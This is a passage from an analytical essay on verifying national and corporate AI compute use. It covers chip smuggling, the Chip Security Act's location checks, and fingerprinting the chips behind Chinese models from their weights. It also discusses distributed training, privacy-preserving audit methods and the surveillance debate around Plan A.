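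Purchasing records are another source of evidence. Fakti.bg describes a Reuters analysis of more than 150 procurement, investment and construction documents, which identified Chinese computing projects worth about $3.2 billion tied to restricted Nvidia chips. These documents show demand for the chips, but some of the projects may never have received them.

All these figures concern chips that were, or may have been, smuggled across a border. An American operator could leave chips out of its usage report without smuggling them. But the figures do show that anyone relying on sales records alone can lose track of tens of thousands of chips.

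### Location checks before Congress

By late 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify that exported advanced chips have not been diverted to countries such as China. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including site inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves.

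Signals from the chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly they arrive. Servers at known places send the chip a request, and it signs its reply with a private key. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the request was sent, it came from at most 500 km away. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but can't make it arrive sooner. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Such a test could show that a chip sold to Malaysia hadn't moved to China, but it couldn't distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the same city. Scher and Thiergart name the private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could sign replies from somewhere else.

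Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. At the end of November, the company said it would require many foreign cloud companies to use its fleet software, which weakens the association's objection.

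In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement, and describes on-site audits only as "periodic". Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, since an operator that knows the date can prepare for it. Some American cities have similarly cut pollution on days when they knew it would be monitored.

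Two other bills deal with the supply of chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The Match Act would limit sales of the machines China needs to make its own chips. All three bills were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Kasanmascheff noted in late November, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, that the House had passed its version without comparable provisions.

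On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the three bills in the final package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the package as of 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures now seem likely to become law.

The former congressman in Townhall opposes them. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. If chip buyers also avoided American products, more of the world's computing would run on hardware that no American registry covers. The Chip Security Act also wouldn't help a regulator find undeclared chips at home, because it applies only to chips sent abroad.

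### Identifying the chips behind a finished model

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The report identified the type of chip behind several Chinese models from their published weights alone.

Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with a sequence of random-looking numbers determined by a starting value, the seed. The chip divides the job among many small workers, called threads. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers end up at positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who recovers the seed and the arrangement can work out how many workers there were.

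The number of threads depends on the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 processing units, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. At 2,048 threads per unit, the totals are 270,336, 303,104 and 311,296 threads, respectively.

Training changes most of the starting weights, but some survive. For example, a model may have weights that training never adjusts because they are reserved for symbols that never appeared in its training data. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for those that reproduced these traces, then tested the results on weights he had left out of the search. He calculated that the best accidental match would be about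 8 standard deviations above chance. The strongest matches for the six models he linked to Blackwell were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had announced their hardware, and it matched the announcement every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. That is a strong result for a new method, but with only 24 models, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

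The six models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper chips. The evidence is strongest for V4-Flash, because DePue repeated the first step on real hardware. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights, while an older H100 reproduced none. With the same seed, the H100 reproduced the surviving weights of DeepSeek's earlier V3, which the B300 could not. A GB200 reproduced all 13 rows tested from Kimi K3.

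AMD's MI300X chip can leave the same pattern if someone switches off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. The MI300X is also restricted, so even if the companies used it, they would still be using hardware that needs a licence.

The method works only on models whose weights are public. It identifies the chip that created the starting weights, but the developer could have trained the model on other machines. The findings "do not establish where the chips were located", in DePue's words, nor do they show how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. In mid-November, shortly before the Commerce Department's new rule on foreign data centres took effect, it was not illegal for Chinese companies to rent Blackwell chips outside China, as far as Tom's Hardware could tell.

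Outside confirmation is also limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he doesn't name them. According to a 14 November analysis cited in Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code lacked data for two of the six models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. No technical rebuttal seems to have appeared, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports no comment from the companies in the sources it reviewed.

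The method could catch an operator that left a whole type of chip out of its usage report. If a company declared only Hopper chips but its new model's starting weights came from Blackwell chips, it would have to explain where the Blackwells were. An auditor with access to a closed model's weights could run the same test in private. The test wouldn't show how many chips the operator had left out or how long they ran.

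DePue estimated that training took around 4,500 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 and around 3,000 for V4-Pro, running for two to three months. He based this on each model's size and likely training data, and isn't confident in the numbers. Both are below 6,600, the fewest chips that even the strictest version of the invented inventory could reliably detect. Yet 4,500 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would do 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to pass the European threshold, even at the example's peak speed, which is lower than Blackwell's.

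### Training spread over many small sites

Kimi K3 may also show how small sites can be combined to train one model. The Information reported that Moonshot used chips belonging to two Chinese companies, neither of which had enough for the whole job. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Moonshot had to connect many eight-chip servers across the companies' data centres. The account comes from unnamed sources and doesn't fully match DePue's. Eight-chip Blackwell servers normally contain the B200 or B300, but he matched K3 to the GB200 or GB300. Both could be right if Moonshot created the starting weights on different machines from the ones it used for training.

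Chips in ordinary training exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published one called Streaming DiLoCo, in which the chips keep computing while they exchange updates. They wrote that the next task was to study how to tune and scale such methods, including for larger models and more groups (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 398*). It is therefore still uncertain how much efficiency a frontier-sized run would lose if a developer spread it over dozens of sites.

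Splitting hidden computing across many sites makes each site harder to detect but gives a verifier more chances to find one. Ten sites of 5,000 chips have the same combined peak speed as one site of 50,000. If an investigator had a 10% chance of finding each site within a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 65%, and network records there might lead to the others. If the chance per site were only 1%, the chance of finding at least one would be just under 10%. More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and electricity contracts, so more people might reveal the operation.

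Spreading the work out also weakens any rule that exempts small data centres. Scher and Thiergart think it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small ones, but for sites the verifier knows about, they suggest a less intrusive option, which is to limit how fast data can pass between a group of, say, 128 chips and the outside world. With a limit of 10 million bits per second, the group could send out 100,000 tokens of text a second, at about 17 bits each, and use less than a fifth of the limit. But sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, would take 18 days. Compressing the updates would make the limit less effective, so the verifier would have to lower it as compression methods improved.

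A chip inventory is less affected, because 50,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the records wherever they are. That is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer counting chips to searching for data centres.

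## Whether the checking is worth what it exposes

An inventory that could reveal 50,000 missing chips would also show its holder where all the other chips are. Critics of compute reports object even to checks that work, because they fear that checking would reveal secrets or give governments too much power. Some also doubt that compute is still worth counting.

### What usage records give away

Suppose the operator in the running example publishes monthly totals, and its training jumps from 20 million chip-hours to 40 million for two months before falling back. Competitors could guess that a new model was coming, and roughly when. Governments have more to lose, because the same data centres may serve chatbots, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that records of chips, networks and traffic could show a rival which sites do national-security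 work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing.

In an August article in War on the Rocks, Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Each extra record a monitor sees makes cheating harder but also exposes something a rival could exploit. If the inspected government withholds records, opponents of the treaty can use the remaining doubt to demand more access, which makes that government more afraid of spying. AI speeds up this cycle, since software that can spot a hidden training run can also extract other secrets from the same data, even years later. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

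The test-ban talks of 1963 had a similar problem. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, where they might also have spied. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, both political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a ban could also point out that an explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal. How much this mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side could choose the assumptions that suited it.

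The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about other things, including inspection procedures, so the gap between three and seven inspections a year doesn't by itself explain why they failed to agree on a comprehensive test ban. But the treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

Daley offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it would be for compute. Its strength depends on how much a verifier has to see to become more confident.

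### Ways to check while seeing less

Past arms-control treaties often avoided the most sensitive objects. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that agreements between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers, and didn't verify the dismantling of the warheads. A compute agreement could likewise count chips and chip-hours without inspecting the models, but that wouldn't show what the chips were used for.

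A verifier could check a job's purpose using sealed records, which the operator keeps and opens only when challenged. In Cankaya's design, the operator loads the challenged records into a secure facility, which releases only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents the same system as a working draft and does not cover secret data centres.

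The facility could be a data centre that two rival governments have inspected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, given serious effort, such a scheme could be verifying compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Software could do much of the inspecting. Lawfare points out that human inspectors notice and remember more than they need, whereas both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it keeps only the result.

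How much a check exposes depends on the number of answers it returns as well as the length of each. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that one country writes and the other runs on its own AI systems' inputs and outputs. The classifier can return only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee with no outside connection could examine the forbidden cases. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a single monthly verdict on a usage report would reveal almost nothing, but a million answers could in principle carry dozens of pages of text.

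Some of these methods already work on a small scale. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated mutually inspected code with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Lawfare. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs safety tests on the Llama-3.1 model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, so the auditor doesn't see the model and the developer doesn't see the test questions. Anthropic's FlashProve can prove short answers without revealing a model's weights.

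None of these demonstrations checked a full usage report. The sealed-record system, the shared data centre and the treaty classifier are still proposals, and Baker and colleagues say that even small clusters trusted by both sides still have to be built. Enclaves also depend on the kind of hardware protection that researchers keep breaking. Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that it is unclear whether the security assumptions of enclaves are acceptable for this purpose.

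There may also be theoretical limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites results showing that some computations that consult a black box can't be checked quickly, even without a privacy requirement. Methods that need less computation can reveal more. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) avoid a full proof by having the provider show the verifier a few randomly chosen values from inside the model's computation. A zero-knowledge proof would have hidden those values.

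Daley wants any treaty system to pass tests of how much information it leaks when it is questioned repeatedly and its answers are combined with other data. Researchers have measured such leakage for six narrow verification tasks, but those measurements are far from a test against a hostile state.

### Whether registering chips means mass surveillance

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that whoever controls the world's compute could make authoritarian rule permanent. The writer, who claims a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips are a general-purpose technology, so controlling them closely would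 intrude on everyone who uses them. Shavit had hoped for a mechanism that would catch only the dangerous uses, but thedavidsj spent months looking for one and concluded that it probably doesn't exist.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would use optical taps in data centres to give governments physical access to what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer. Some consumer services would keep no record of conversations, but if every kind of service grew to its permitted size, those with a firm guarantee of this would have about one millionth of the computing power. The plan contains elaborate threats to hold governments to the deal on chips, but nothing similar to hold them to the promise of privacy. If most business and politics came to run on AI, as the plan expects, the taps would give governments something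 like access to every file on everyone's computer.

The author Ramez Naam, whom thezvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the proposals violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect free speech and limit searches. He accepts that the plan's intent is anti-authoritarian.

Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, replies on Astral Codex Ten by comparing chip rules to the rules for addictive medicines, which have not turned America into a surveillance state. He distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the harm of enforcing it. The ban on cocaine led to police raids and street searches, whereas the rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax mostly cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories and larger companies. They would also leave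 homes alone, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

Alexander concedes that the plan has some real drawbacks. Chip companies would go from being regulated about as much as the average industry to being regulated more than about 95% of industries. After 2030, the plan would also stop the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can run privately. If production of consumer devices headed towards twice its current level, governments might have to tax the devices or require chips that can't train AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten accepts controls only on hardware too powerful to run at home, and only if the limit rises as technology improves.

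The comparison with medicines is persuasive for registering chips and reporting chip-hours, because neither requires anyone to read a conversation. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* is critical of AI regulation, but it accepts that hardware limits are the easiest to reconcile with individual rights and that total FLOP is an objective measure that treats companies equally.

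The surveillance objection is stronger when auditors check what the chips were used for. In the running example, if auditors opened the records behind 300 random chip-hours a month, about 190 of those hours would be inference. On Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of the compute per question, at 40% utilisation, those inference hours would cover roughly 340,000 questions and answers. Auditors could avoid reading them by matching only accounts, times and bills, or by having software check the text in a sealed facility. A law on usage reports should specify which method auditors use.

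A verification system should also keep measurement separate from control. Plan A would eventually let either the US or China halt the chips, but reporting usage doesn't require that power. Baker and colleagues list the centralisation of information and power among the possible harms of verification. They urge caution with devices that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

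Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, replied to *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* that the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private inference. He also argued that an unrestrained race would leave fewer companies and countries with frontier AI, making surveillance worse. One commenter was unconvinced, objecting that the US government now has to go through a company to get a conversation and that a tap would remove that step.

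### Whether compute is still worth counting

Compute is becoming a poorer guide to what AI can do because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. If, for illustration, that amount halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. The 6,600 hidden chips that the best inventory could barely detect could then do what takes 53,000 chips today.

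Improvements after pre-training further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes the former American threshold. Daley points out that reasoning models can also gain new abilities by doing more computation before they answer, without another training run.

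The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) considers it a category error to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons, because countries are competing over industrial inputs. But compute is the first input on its list, so its argument supports knowing how much compute each side has, even if a cap makes no sense.

The shift to inference is a serious problem for thresholds based on a single training run, but less so for reports that cover all of an operator's compute. If the operator in the example moved 10 million chip-hours from training to inference, the verifier would see both figures change. The report still wouldn't show whether the extra inference had made the system more dangerous. Regulators need to test the model to find that out. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with such tests and with the number of users.

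Thresholds can also change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, and evidence that models above a threshold pose little risk would be a reason to raise them. A cap on the share of compute used for research depends less on a fixed number of FLOP, because it is meant to limit how many experiments a company can run, but more efficient experiments would still weaken it.

Giving up on verifying compute use could lead to more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, whatever chips they use. Its methods include interviews with high-risk researchers, secure channels for whistleblowers and monitoring of scientific papers. The interviews have a precedent, since chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to interview staff. But someone who objects to compute reports as a threat to freedom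 would probably like these measures even less.

### How much doubt to accept

How much error is acceptable depends on what happens if a false report goes unnoticed. Suppose a country taxes compute at 10% of an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. An operator that used 72 million chip-hours a month and left 5% of them out of its reports would avoid $720,000 in tax each month. If auditors found the omission a year later, the government could still collect the tax with a penalty, so it has little reason to demand to see every job.

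Under a pledge to slow research, the same 5% would let a company double its allowance of 3.6 million chip-hours. Its rivals would care about this much more than a tax office would, because they had slowed their own research in return. They could speed up again once they found out, but they couldn't recover the lost time. A monthly audit with fines and protection for whistleblowers might satisfy them if the auditor kept each company's secrets from the others.

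A treaty between rivals has to meet a stricter standard because neither side can take the other to a court it trusts. The undeclared 5% could pass the European threshold in about two months, and nobody can recall a model after others have copied it. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even a "trustless" system requires trust in the initial chip counts, the measuring equipment and the people who settle disputes. Each government must also trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Plan A aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, but he notes that its own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track.

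A comment under *introduction for and reactions to plan a* gives the plan's modelled estimates of what could still go wrong. A secret project would have about a 10% chance of developing AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without detection, and the deal itself would have about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then. These are best guesses, and even if the 10% were exact, governments could disagree about whether it was acceptable. A government that expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster might gladly accept it, while one that expects AI to develop like any other technology might not think the inspections worthwhile.

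According to thezvi, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks this disagreement about the future of AI underlies much of the argument over Plan A. Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. thezvi doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have ignored earlier warning signs.

Daley proposes that governments, AI companies and independent scientists jointly test what each monitoring method can detect and what it leaks before anyone commits to a negotiating position. This would make it harder for opponents to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that a treaty couldn't work. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system later drew on its results. That work took two decades,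 so Daley proposes short rounds of testing for AI, which could begin as unofficial exercises.
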